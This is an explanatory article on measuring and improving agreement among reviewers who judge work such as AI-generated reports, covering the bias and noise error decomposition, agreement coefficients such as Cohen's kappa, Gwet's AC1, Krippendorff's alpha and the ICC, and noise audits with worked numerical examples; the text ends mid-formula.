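# Calibration across reviewers: measuring how far professional judgments diverge and using the divergence to improve decisions

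## What does it mean for reviewers to be calibrated with one another?

Calibration across reviewers means getting people who judge the same kind of work to apply the same standard. Universities calibrate examiners, clinical researchers calibrate the staff who rate patients' symptoms, and companies calibrate the people who check what AI systems produce. They do this because competent people often judge the same thing differently. Calibration may make their judgments more accurate or only more similar, and the two are easy to confuse.

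Suppose an AI system writes a market report for a client, and three analysts separately score it 52, 64 and 70 out of 100. The firm only sends clients reports that score 65 or more. If just one of these analysts had reviewed the report, the client would receive it only if that reviewer was the third analyst.

Even reviewers with the expertise to judge a piece of work can disagree often. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a test in which experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts who judged the same pair reached the same verdict 58% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance, though ten pairs is a small sample.

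### The terms

A reviewer is a person who judges an output, and may be called a rater, annotator, grader, examiner or coder, depending on the field. Reviewers work from a rubric, which consists of written criteria and a scale. A rubric whose only criterion is "high quality" provides very little guidance, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, because each reviewer still has to decide what counts as high quality.

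Agreement is how often, or how closely, reviewers' verdicts on the same case match. Anyone can calculate it from the verdicts alone, and can use one of several coefficients, some of which adjust for agreement by chance. Accuracy is how close a verdict is to the correct answer, so measuring it also requires someone to say what the correct answer is and how they know.

Sometimes events or measurements supply the correct answer, which is then called a known outcome. A biopsy can confirm or refute an AI system's reading of a scan, and next year's sales figures will show how good this year's forecast was. Most reports, essays and moderation decisions never get such an answer, so organisations use a reference mark, a verdict they treat as correct because a senior reviewer or an expert panel gave it. Engineers often call it a gold label, and testing specialists a true score.

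A reference mark is still somebody's opinion. *ADAPTS* (2026), a study of automated symptom rating, used two sets of recorded clinical interviews. For one set, the reference mark was the median score of two or more raters. The other set had only single ratings, so a senior clinical rater with 13 years' experience of checking ratings rescored the high-discrepancy recordings blind. Against this expert's scores, the AI system's total error was 22 points and the original human raters' was 26. The AI system was therefore closer to one expert's opinion of a selected set of difficult recordings. Whether it was also closer to the patients' actual condition depends on how accurate that expert was.

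### Two meanings of "calibrated"

In the study of forecasting, calibration describes the probabilities a person states. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the standard definition: a person is calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of true statements among all those assigned a given probability equals that probability. If a person gives many statements a probability of 80% and only 70% prove true, the person is overconfident, and if 95% do, underconfident. Someone who gives a statement a probability of 0.7 has not necessarily made a mistake if it turns out false, but certainly has if only 25 of 10,000 such independent statements turn out true. Testing calibration always requires known outcomes, such as the next day's rain gauge reading.

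Examiners use the word "calibrated" differently. Advance HE's *Calibration Standards* (2019), which makes the case for calibrating examiners in British universities, quotes the Australian researcher Royce Sadler. He describes a calibrated academic as one whose grades are consistent with those that similarly calibrated colleagues would give, without constant cross-checking. People who evaluate AI systems have adopted this usage. For *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three annotators separately scored the same five sessions with a voice assistant on eight dimensions. They then met with a moderator, discussed their differences and agreed on how to read the rubric where it was ambiguous, before scoring the main batch of 209 sessions. This kind of exercise is called a calibration session, and calibration across reviewers means calibration in Sadler's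 sense.

Two forecasters can both be calibrated against outcomes and still disagree with each other every day. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated. A colleague who says "90%" on a quarter of mornings and "10%" on the rest is also perfectly calibrated if it rains on 90% of the days in the first group and 10% of those in the second.

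Reviewers can fail in the opposite way. Sadler's definition compares a marker with other calibrated markers and makes no mention of a correct grade, so a whole discipline of equally lenient examiners would satisfy the letter of it. (The word "reliability" is a trap here too. Lichtenstein and colleagues list it among the older names for a forecaster's calibration, while in AI evaluation "inter-rater reliability" means consistency between reviewers.)

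### Bias, noise and the error equation

The relation between agreement and accuracy has an exact form. Kahneman, a psychologist who spent most of his career on errors of judgment, told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that the equation is "completely trivial" and still extremely important:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Bias is the average error that a group of reviewers shares. Noise is the unwanted variation among their judgments of the same case.

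If an expert panel gave the market report a score of 60, and the panel was right, then the analysts' scores of 52, 64 and 70 have errors of −8, +4 and +10. The average error is +2, which is the bias. Noise is measured from the analysts' own average, 62. Their scores differ from it by −10, +2 and +8, and the squares of these differences (100, 4 and 64) average 56, which is the noise squared. The equation adds the squared bias to the squared noise, giving 4 + 56 = 60. This matches the average of the squared errors (64, 16 and 100), which is also 60.

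For any set of scores, the reviewers' average squared error equals the square of the group's shared error plus the average squared difference between each reviewer's score and the group average. Each reviewer's error is the shared error plus that reviewer's difference from the group average. Squaring this sum and averaging over the group removes the cross term, because differences from an average always add up to zero.

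If the three analysts hold a calibration session and come out in perfect agreement, how much the session helped depends on which judgment they settled on.

| Scores | Bias squared | Noise squared | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52, 64, 70 (no session) | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| All three at 62 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All three at 70 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All three at 52 | 64 | 0 | 64 |

If a group agrees on its own average score, it removes the noise and leaves the bias unchanged, so its error cannot rise. Agreeing on any other score may add more bias than the noise it removes. In this example, the session reduces error only if the agreed score lies between about 52.3 and 67.7. If the analysts adopt the view of their strictest or most lenient member, they do worse than when they disagreed. With the firm's cut-off of 65, one analyst in three would have sent out a report that deserved to stay in before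 the session, and all three would after agreeing on 70.

Squared error is a choice of measure that gives large misses heavy weight. One miss of ten points counts as much as 25 misses of two points. That suits a firm that can tolerate small misses but badly wants to avoid large ones. A firm with other priorities might weigh errors differently, and then total error would no longer be a simple sum of bias and noise terms.

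Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare judgments to shots at a shooting arcade. One team's five shots cluster tightly around the bull's-eye, while another team's are systematically off target. Without the target, nobody could tell which of two tight clusters belonged to the more accurate team. Reviewers' judgments often have to be compared in the same way, without known correct answers. As Kahneman explained to Nesterak, an organisation can still measure its noise by giving many reviewers the same cases (a noise audit), but it needs the correct answers to measure its bias.

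*LitReview Arena* (2026), for example, compared two language models with a group of human experts as judges of AI-written literature reviews. The two models agreed with each other at a rate above 0.7 on every dimension, including those where they matched the experts poorly. The paper suggests that both models favor fluent, well-formatted text and give too little weight to whether the cited literature supports the claims. The models were measured against expert opinion rather than a known outcome, but the experts also agreed well among themselves (0.861 on overall usefulness), so the gap is hard to attribute to confusion among the experts.

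### Where noise comes from

Level noise is variation that arises because some reviewers are harsher than others across all cases. Pattern noise arises because reviewers rank or weigh particular cases differently. Occasion noise is variation in one reviewer's judgments of the same case at different times.

Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, explain all three with a pair of criminal court judges. Judge A is tough on average and Judge B is lenient, which is level noise. But A goes easier on certain offences, and B is severe when the victim was especially vulnerable, so they would also rank the same ten defendants differently, which is pattern noise. Each judge also decides a little differently when tired or in a hurry, which is occasion noise. They think pattern noise is in many cases the largest of the three, and hard to combat because it reflects people's values and tastes.

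It helps to separate level from pattern when comparing reviewers. If one reviewer gives two reports 50 and 60, and another gives them 60 and 70, they rank the reports identically and differ only in severity. Suppose instead that the first gives 50 and 70 and the second gives 70 and 50. Neither is harsher on average, but they disagree about which report is better, and asking either of them to be stricter or more generous would not resolve that disagreement.

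The squares of the different kinds of noise also add up. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) applies the scheme to cancer doctors outlining tumours on scans, and defines the square of the total (system noise) as level noise squared plus pattern noise squared. It counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise, while Sibony and Sunstein list it separately.

Occasion noise is the easiest to overlook, since few organisations show a reviewer the same case twice. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals that AI systems generated from patents, and asked experts to score some of the proposals again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same; the rest moved by one point, more of them up than down. The shares are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests a small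 sample, and some of the movement may reflect experience gained in between. Still, if reviewers do not reliably agree with their own earlier scores, that limits how closely they can agree with each other.

### Why consistency matters even without a correct answer

So far agreement has looked like an unreliable means to accuracy, but organisations also want it for its own sake. In a study of criminal sentencing that Sibony and Sunstein cite, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average. No later event will reveal the correct sentence, but a defendant who drew the harsher judge still has a grievance, because similar cases should be treated alike.

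Degrees raise the same problem. Advance HE argues that it is unfair to students if a first-class degree stands for different levels of achievement at different universities, and that employers may then stop believing the high grades some institutions award. British universities have produced many written standards, but these have not solved the problem because examiners still interpret them differently.

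Calibration also matters for automated graders, which developers often train or tune to imitate human verdicts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that if the experts cannot apply the rubric consistently, a model that copies one of them may learn a temporary convention instead of the quality the rubric describes.

Reviewers who score consistently with one another treat reports fairly, but their scores can still be wrong. If three analysts all score 10 points too high, they treat every report alike, yet clients still receive reports that should have been held back.

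### When variation is not a fault

In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony insists that noise means unwanted variation. If two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong, and nobody wants that variation. Kahneman's examples of welcome variety are film reviewers and teams whose members bring different expertise to different parts of a problem. He uses "noise" mainly for variation within organisations that want their judgments to be consistent.

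Many tasks fall between the diagnosis and the film review. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, sort tasks by how much they depend on the reviewer's own experience. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one right answer, so disagreement there is error. Classifying images leaves some room for ambiguity. Deciding whether a remark is sexist depends on a person's background and beliefs, and for such tasks Kraus and Kroll would record the disagreement and analyse it.

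They also retell a cautionary tale about researchers who classified television programmes by violence and pushed hard for high agreement. The researchers achieved it, but with a scheme that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have accepted.

Lin and colleagues similarly suggest that their nine experts may all be applying reasonable standards even when they weigh novelty against market size differently. That is plausible for business proposals, but it can also be used to excuse careless reviewing, because readers cannot tell from the scores alone whether a disagreement reflects a considered difference of outlook or a careless reading.

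When the task itself does not settle whether reviewers should agree, the purpose of their verdicts can. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) point out that a researcher studying beliefs about hate speech needs reviewers to give their own opinions, while a social media company enforcing a content policy needs them to apply the policy, whatever they think of it. To show the difference, they gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. Members of the first group, who were asked for their personal opinions, agreed with one another 73.9% of the time on average. Members of the second, who were told to apply detailed guidelines, agreed 93.7% of the time. Members of the third were asked the same question as the second group but given only a short definition of hate speech, and they agreed 72.5% of the time,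 no more than the first group.

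## How is agreement between reviewers measured?

The percentages in the hate-speech experiment are raw agreement, which is the share of cases on which two reviewers give the same verdict, averaged over all pairs of reviewers. Raw agreement is easy to calculate, but it includes agreement by chance. Two people who pass or fail each AI output by tossing a coin will agree about half the time. Two people who each pass a random 90% of outputs will agree on about 82% of them, because both will pass 81% and both will fail 1%. An agreement rate of 80% is therefore well above chance if reviewers pass about half of the outputs, but slightly below chance if they pass 90%.

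Most agreement coefficients subtract the agreement expected by chance. They differ in how they define chance, and on some data this changes the result greatly.

### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen published the best-known coefficient in 1960. It applies to two reviewers who sort the same cases into categories:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement the two reviewers would reach if they kept their own pass rates but gave their verdicts independently of each other. If reviewer A passes a share $p_A$ of the outputs and reviewer B a share $p_B$, then

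$$p_e = p_A\,p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

The denominator of the first fraction is the difference between perfect agreement and the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is the reviewers' agreement above chance, divided by that difference. A kappa of 1 means they always agreed, 0 means they agreed as often as independent verdicts would, and a negative kappa means they agreed less often than that.

Suppose two reviewers check 100 outputs from each of two AI systems. The first system often fails and the second seldom does.

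| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 40 | 78 |
| Both fail | 40 | 2 |
| Only A passes | 10 | 10 |
| Only B passes | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Each reviewer's pass rate | 50% | 88% |

In the balanced set, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. In the lopsided set, chance agreement is 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.789, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.05. The reviewers disagreed on 20 outputs in each set, but kappa makes their agreement look decent in the balanced set and very poor in the lopsided one.

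Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it is common in evaluations of AI systems, where most outputs may be acceptable. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal issues from court judgments, two sets of ratings of the same quality matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. Yet weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was −0.11.

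Kappa is exactly zero whenever one reviewer passes everything, because observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the other reviewer's pass rate. This happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), in which two people checked the work of an AI pipeline that searches social media comments for AI harms.

### Gwet's AC1 and the dispute over chance

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to avoid the paradox, and a chapter on AgreeStat, a site about agreement statistics, presents it as a "paradox-resistant alternative" to kappa. The formula has the same shape, but puts a different quantity in the place of $p_e$:

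$$AC1 = \frac{p_o - p_\gamma}{1 - p_\gamma}, \qquad p_\gamma = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the average of the two reviewers' pass rates. (For $K$ categories with overall shares $\pi_k$, *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) gives the general form, $p_\gamma = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$.) In the balanced set $p_\gamma$ is 0.50 and AC1 is 0.60, the same as kappa. In the lopsided set it is 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.211, and AC1 is (0.80 − 0.211) / (1 − 0.211), about 0.75.

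The two coefficients differ because Cohen and Gwet model chance agreement differently. Cohen calculates the agreement expected if reviewers guessed on every case, passing cases at the same rates as the real reviewers. Vach and Gerke (2023) explain in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa* that Gwet assumes a reviewer is certain about some cases and guesses on the rest, with equal odds of pass or fail. Nobody can observe which cases were guessed, so Gwet estimates their number from how evenly the verdicts divide, taking an even split as a sign of much guessing and a lopsided one as a sign of little. As a result, $p_\gamma$ is small when verdicts are lopsided, while Cohen's $p_e$ is large.

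Gwet's side has some good arguments. Imagine two reviewers who each judge any output correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of outputs whatever the mix. If half the outputs are bad, their kappa is 0.64. If only one in twenty is bad, it falls to 0.25, although neither reviewer has become any worse. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, also cite simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. AC1 became much more popular after Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, tried both on diagnoses of personality disorder. (Gwet was one of the co-authors.)

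But AC1 isn't stable either. For the same two imaginary reviewers, it rises from 0.64 to 0.76 as bad outputs become rare. Vach and Gerke mainly object that AC1 can be high even when the reviewers' verdicts are unrelated. If each reviewer in the lopsided set had passed 88% of outputs at random, their expected AC1 would have been 0.73, barely below the 0.75 they got. Vach and Gerke also work through the table that would result if both reviewers had passed the two outputs they both failed. In that table the reviewers never fail the same output, which is the worst agreement possible at a 90% pass rate. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 rises slightly, to 0.76.

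Researchers interpret high raw agreement with a low kappa in opposite ways. *Move Fast and Mend Things* treats its low kappas as an artefact and relies on its high raw agreement and AC1. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three language models labelled treatment recommendations and agreed very often on one label, because all three nearly always answered "false". That paper interprets the low kappa as real disagreement about which answers were the exceptions.

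The second reading is usually safer for a firm that employs reviewers to catch bad outputs. In the lopsided set, each reviewer failed 12 outputs, but only two of these were the same. Splitting raw agreement by verdict shows this without any assumptions about chance agreement. The two reviewers gave 176 passes between them, of which 156 (89%) were on outputs the other also passed. They gave 24 fails, of which only four (17%) were on outputs the other also failed. A near-zero kappa still doesn't prove that the reviewers are incompetent, since a sample with so few failures gives them little opportunity to show that they can recognise one. Adding more faulty outputs to the sample would be a better remedy than changing the coefficient.

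Menzner and Leidner do not think any correction is right for every purpose. They advise researchers to choose the main coefficient before seeing the results, and to report raw agreement, how common each label was, and at least one alternative coefficient beside it.

### More reviewers and more kinds of verdict

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to any number of reviewers. If $m$ reviewers judge case $i$, and $n_{ij}$ of them put it in category $j$, the agreement on that case is the share of reviewer pairs that match:

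$$P_i = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

When two of three reviewers pass an output and the third fails it, one of the three pairs of reviewers agrees, so $P_i$ is 1/3. The average of $P_i$ over all cases replaces $p_o$ in Cohen's formula, and chance agreement is calculated by squaring each category's share of all ratings and adding the squares.

Fleiss's kappa allows for more than two reviewers, but it also estimates chance agreement differently from Cohen's kappa. Cohen used each reviewer's own pass rate, while Fleiss pooled the rates, as William Scott had done in pi, an earlier coefficient for two reviewers. The difference matters for calibration when one reviewer is more lenient than another. Suppose A had passed and B had failed all 20 of the outputs they disagreed on in the balanced set. A would then pass 60% and B 40%. The pooled coefficient would stay at 0.60, but Cohen's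 kappa would rise to 0.62, because two people with different pass rates would agree less often by chance.

*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap of this kind, which appeared when a new annotator joined a team labelling news and Reddit posts. The new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of the items and one of the returning annotators in 30.0%, and the two agreed on 54%. Their AC1 was 0.08, while Cohen's kappa, calculated from the same percentages, would be about 0.19. Because kappa can come out higher when one annotator is much stricter than another, a team should be wary of using it to judge whether its members share a standard.

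Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, is for two reviewers using ordered grades, where confusing a 1 with a 2 is less serious than confusing a 1 with a 5:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of cases to which A gave grade $i$ and B gave grade $j$, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty. Linear weights set the penalty to the distance between the grades, and quadratic weights set it to the distance squared, so a three-grade miss is penalized nine times as much as a one-grade miss. The choice of weights can change the result noticeably. *From Judgments to Issues* found a kappa of 0.64 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights for the legal language of the extracted issues.

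Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, is the most general of these measures. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between verdicts on the same case, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between verdicts drawn at random from the whole pool, regardless of case or reviewer. An alpha of 0.70 means that reviewers looking at the same case disagreed 30% as much as random pairs of verdicts would. The user decides how to measure disagreement. For categories it is 0 if two verdicts match and 1 if they don't, and for numerical scores it is usually the squared difference. With two reviewers, unordered categories and no gaps in the data, alpha is almost identical to Scott's pi. (James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, an otherwise useful guide for language researchers, equates it with Cohen's kappa,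 which is true only when the two reviewers use the categories equally often, and then only approximately.)

Lopsided data causes the same problem for alpha as for kappa. In *Exposía*, Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues (2026) had university instructors grade students' project proposals, and the students' reviews of one another's proposals, twice each. Raw agreement with credit for near misses averaged 0.79 for the proposals and 0.89 for the reviews, while alpha averaged 0.20 and 0.13. The instructors therefore graded the reviews more consistently than the proposals by raw agreement, but less consistently by alpha. On several criteria more than 90% of the grades were the same, and on one group of criteria raw agreement was 0.98 and alpha was −0.01. Zyska and colleagues consider raw agreement more informative in such cases. It shows that the instructors rarely gave different grades, but not whether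 they would agree on which work was unusual.

A related problem arises when reviewers tick several faults from a long list, because boxes that both reviewers leave empty can count as agreement. In an example from Menzner and Leidner, annotators labelled sentences from news articles using a list of 31 types of bias. For one sentence, the first annotator chose two types and the second chose three completely different ones. They still agreed on 26 of the 31 boxes, or 84%, because both had left those boxes empty. Adding irrelevant types to the list would raise that figure further. Empty boxes sometimes do matter, such as when aircraft engineers go through a checklist of possible defects. When they don't, researchers can measure disagreement by how much the chosen labels overlap, and use that measure in alpha.

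### Numerical scores

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, often the first choice for scores out of 100, measures how closely two reviewers' scores rise and fall together in a straight line. A constant gap between the scores doesn't affect it. Suppose A gives four reports 50, 60, 70 and 80, while B gives them 40, 50, 60 and 70. The correlation is 1, the maximum, even though B scores every report ten points lower. With the firm's cut-off of 65, A would send out two of these reports and B only one.

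The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, can include that gap. It divides the variance that comes from real differences between cases by the total variance. In its "consistency" form the total leaves out differences in severity between reviewers, and in its "absolute agreement" form it includes them:

$$ICC_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cases}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{cases}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}} \qquad ICC_{\text{absolute}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cases}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{cases}} + \sigma^2_{\text{severity}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

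The severity term is level noise, and the last term covers all other differences between reviewers. For the four reports, the variance between cases is 166.7, the variance in severity is 50, and the remaining variance is zero.

| Measure, for the same eight scores | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement, one reviewer | 0.77 |
| ICC, absolute agreement, average of two reviewers | 0.87 |
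| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.71 |

Which form to use depends on how the scores will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* illustrates this with ratings of photographs. It's acceptable for one rater to be more generous than another if a researcher only wants the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but not if the researcher selects every face above a fixed score. The firm also uses a cut-off, so it needs absolute agreement.

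The other main choice is between the reliability of one reviewer and that of an average. The average form for $k$ reviewers divides the severity and remaining variances by $k$, since differences between reviewers partly cancel out. It can therefore make reviewers who agree poorly look reliable. In *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, four reviewers assessed medical guidelines, and their ICC was 0.73 for a single reviewer and 0.91 for the average of all four. The gap was larger for one of the behaviours rated in *Development of a Performance Monitoring Instrument for Rating Explosives Search Dog Performance*. The average form gave 0.752, above the study's threshold of 0.7 for good reliability, while the single-rater form gave 0.168. Correlations between pairs of raters on that behaviour ranged from 0.72 down to −0.66, so at least one pair tended to rank the dogs in opposite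 orders.

*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) recommends reporting the form of the coefficient that matches actual practice. If four reviewers take part in the reliability study but only one will score each report afterwards, the study should report the single-reviewer coefficient.

*Intraclass correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) sets out six forms of the ICC, and Koo and Li list ten. The forms differ partly in who the reviewers are. One-way models are for studies in which different reviewers score different cases. Two-way models are for studies in which the same reviewers score every case, and they treat those reviewers either as a sample from a larger population or as the only reviewers of interest. Both two-way approaches give the same number, but researchers can generalise to other reviewers only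 if they treat the reviewers as a sample. An ICC is very hard to interpret if its form isn't reported.

The ICC has a problem similar to the one with lopsided data, because it falls when the cases are too alike. If A had scored the four reports 60, 62, 64 and 66, and B had again given each ten points less, the absolute-agreement ICC for one reviewer would drop from 0.77 to 0.12. The gap between the reviewers would be the same, but it would be much larger relative to the differences between the reports. Koo and Li therefore recommend at least 30 varied cases and three reviewers.

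### Cut-offs and sampling error

The most widely used benchmarks for a good score come from the statisticians Landis and Koch, who in 1977 labelled kappas up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They offered no evidence for these boundaries and, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, acknowledged that they were arbitrary. Under Krippendorff's stricter convention for alpha, researchers rely on data at 0.80 or above, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. He also thought the minimum should be higher when a wrong conclusion would do more harm. For the ICC, Koo and Li call values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and higher values excellent.

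None of these scales can be safely used with another coefficient. By Landis and Koch's labels, the lopsided set shows slight agreement with kappa and substantial agreement with AC1. Two people passing outputs at random would also reach "substantial" on AC1. Vach and Gerke want researchers to stop using the labels for AC1.

Even with a single set of cut-offs, the reliability label can depend on which form of the coefficient is used. By Koo and Li's cut-offs, reliability in *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations* was moderate for a single reviewer and excellent for the four reviewers together.

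Any coefficient calculated from a sample of cases is an estimate, which can be very rough when the sample is small. For the balanced set of 100 outputs, the usual 95% confidence interval around the kappa of 0.60 runs from about 0.44 to 0.76. If the reviewers had judged only 20 outputs in the same proportions, it would run from about 0.25 to 0.95, or from "fair" to "almost perfect". *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of artificial joints, used 59 cases to test kappa against a value of 0.50 with 90% power. Many calibration exercises use far fewer, so a rise in kappa from 0.50 to 0.65 between two small rounds may be due to chance.

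Koo and Li recommend judging reliability by the whole confidence interval. In their example, an ICC of 0.932 has an interval from 0.879 to 0.965, so they describe reliability as "good" to "excellent", though the estimate alone would count as excellent. When there is no convenient formula for the interval, researchers can bootstrap it. They draw cases at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculate the coefficient. They repeat this thousands of times to see how much the coefficient varies.

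An interval calculated this way accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of cases, and a different reviewer may change the result more than different cases would. In Baes and colleagues' second round, a psychology professor agreed with two colleagues on 70% and 85% of items. In the third round, a doctoral student replaced the professor and agreed with the same colleagues on 54% and 55%. The items had changed too, but the student found stigma much more often, which suggests that the change of annotator mattered most.

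### Missing ratings and the choice of measure

In everyday reviewing, few people see every case. Cohen's kappa requires two reviewers who have judged the same cases, and Fleiss's kappa requires the same number of verdicts on each case. Krippendorff's alpha can use any cases that reviewers have in common. A case with three verdicts provides three pairs to compare, a case with two provides one, and a case with a single verdict is excluded. This works well if verdicts are missing by accident. If reviewers skip the cases they find difficult, the remaining verdicts will overstate how much the reviewers agree, and no coefficient can correct for this.

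| Verdicts | Suitable measure | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Categories, two reviewers | Cohen's kappa | Whether the two use the categories at different rates |
| Categories, three or more reviewers | Fleiss's kappa | That every case has the same number of verdicts |
| Categories, one of them rare | Either kappa, with raw agreement for each category | AC1 as a second figure, without kappa's labels |
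| Ordered grades, two reviewers | Weighted kappa | Whether the weights are linear or quadratic |
| Numerical scores | ICC | Consistency or absolute agreement, one reviewer or an average |
| Several labels per case | Alpha, with a measure of overlap | Whether shared empty boxes should count |
| Any of these, with gaps | Alpha | Why the ratings are missing |

For rankings, where only the order matters, a rank correlation such as Spearman's is enough.

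### Agreement on the wrong verdict

High agreement can have bad causes. James points out that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce it, and that tight deadlines may do so too, by pushing reviewers towards the same superficial judgment. A coefficient, calculated from the verdicts alone, can't distinguish these from real skill. (Some statistical models do try to estimate reviewers' error rates without an answer key, but they need further assumptions.)

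Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, which is easy to forget when their verdicts become the answer key. The two annotators in *Move Fast and Mend Things* discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus, which then served as the gold standard for judging the AI pipeline. Their AC1 measures how alike their verdicts were before the discussion, not whether the consensus was correct.

If both reviewers in the balanced set reversed every pass/fail judgment, raw agreement would still be 80% and kappa and AC1 would still be 0.60, but the firm would send out the outputs it had meant to hold back.

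## How much do experts disagree about AI outputs, and why?

In recent studies of AI evaluation, agreement between experts ranges from about 70% to almost 100%. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the experts had to decide. An organisation can look for the sources of the remaining disagreement by running a noise audit, in which many reviewers independently judge the same cases.

### How a noise audit works

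Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) quotes Kahneman's account of the experiment that got him interested in noise. An insurance company wrote some routine cases in which financial firms wanted cover against fraud, and about 50 of its underwriters, who handled such cases every day, put a dollar value on each. Kahneman then took two underwriters at random and divided the difference between their premiums by the average. For example, premiums of $8,000 and $14,000 differ by $6,000 and average $11,000, which gives a difference of 55%.

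The actual median difference was also 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of the book *Noise*. The company's claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, differed by 43%. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments, and the median answer was 10%. The insurer lost business when its quotes were too high and lost money on contracts when they were too low. One of its senior executives estimated the annual cost of noise in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

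The method works for any judgment that several people could make. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Sibony describes an investment firm that gave all its analysts the same accounts for one company and asked them to value it. On average, two analysts' valuations differed by 44%.

A firm that reviews AI outputs could follow the same steps. It first needs a set of realistic cases, chosen with help from people who know the work. (The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit*, which summarizes the book's procedure, puts subject-matter experts on the audit team from the start.) Every reviewer then judges every case, using the same information and scale. Before managers see the results, they can write down how much disagreement they expect, for comparison.

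Reviewers should not see one another's verdicts until everyone has finished. Sibony points out that if the boss gives an opinion first, everyone else moves towards it, and the company never learns how much they disagreed. Kahneman thinks case conferences, where professionals meet to discuss a case, would be ideal for noise audits if everyone judged the case alone beforehand. Usually one person prepares the case and the others come to share that person's view.

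### A worked example

Suppose reviewers A, B and C each score three AI-written reports out of 10.

| | A | B | C | Case average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Case 2 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Case 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Reviewer average | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

Total noise is the variation among scores for the same case. In case 1, the scores differ from the case average by −2, −1 and +3, and the squares of these differences add up to 14. The squares add up to 6 in case 2 and 8 in case 3, for a total of 28 across nine scores. Total noise squared is therefore 28/9, or 3.11.

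Level noise measures how much the reviewers' averages, in the bottom row, differ from the overall average of 6. The differences are −2, 0 and +2, and their squares average 2.67.

To find the pattern noise, the auditor predicts each score from the case average and the reviewer's usual severity, then measures how far the actual score is from the prediction. C usually scores two points above the group, so C's predicted score for case 1 is 8, but C gave 9. For case 2 the prediction is 9, and C gave 8. B scored one point below the prediction on case 1 and one point above it on case 2. The other five scores match their predictions. Squaring the four one-point differences and averaging over all nine scores gives a squared pattern noise of 0.44.

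The two parts add up to the total, 2.67 + 0.44 = 3.11. With $n$ cases, $m$ reviewers and $x_{ij}$ for the score that reviewer $j$ gave case $i$, the general form is

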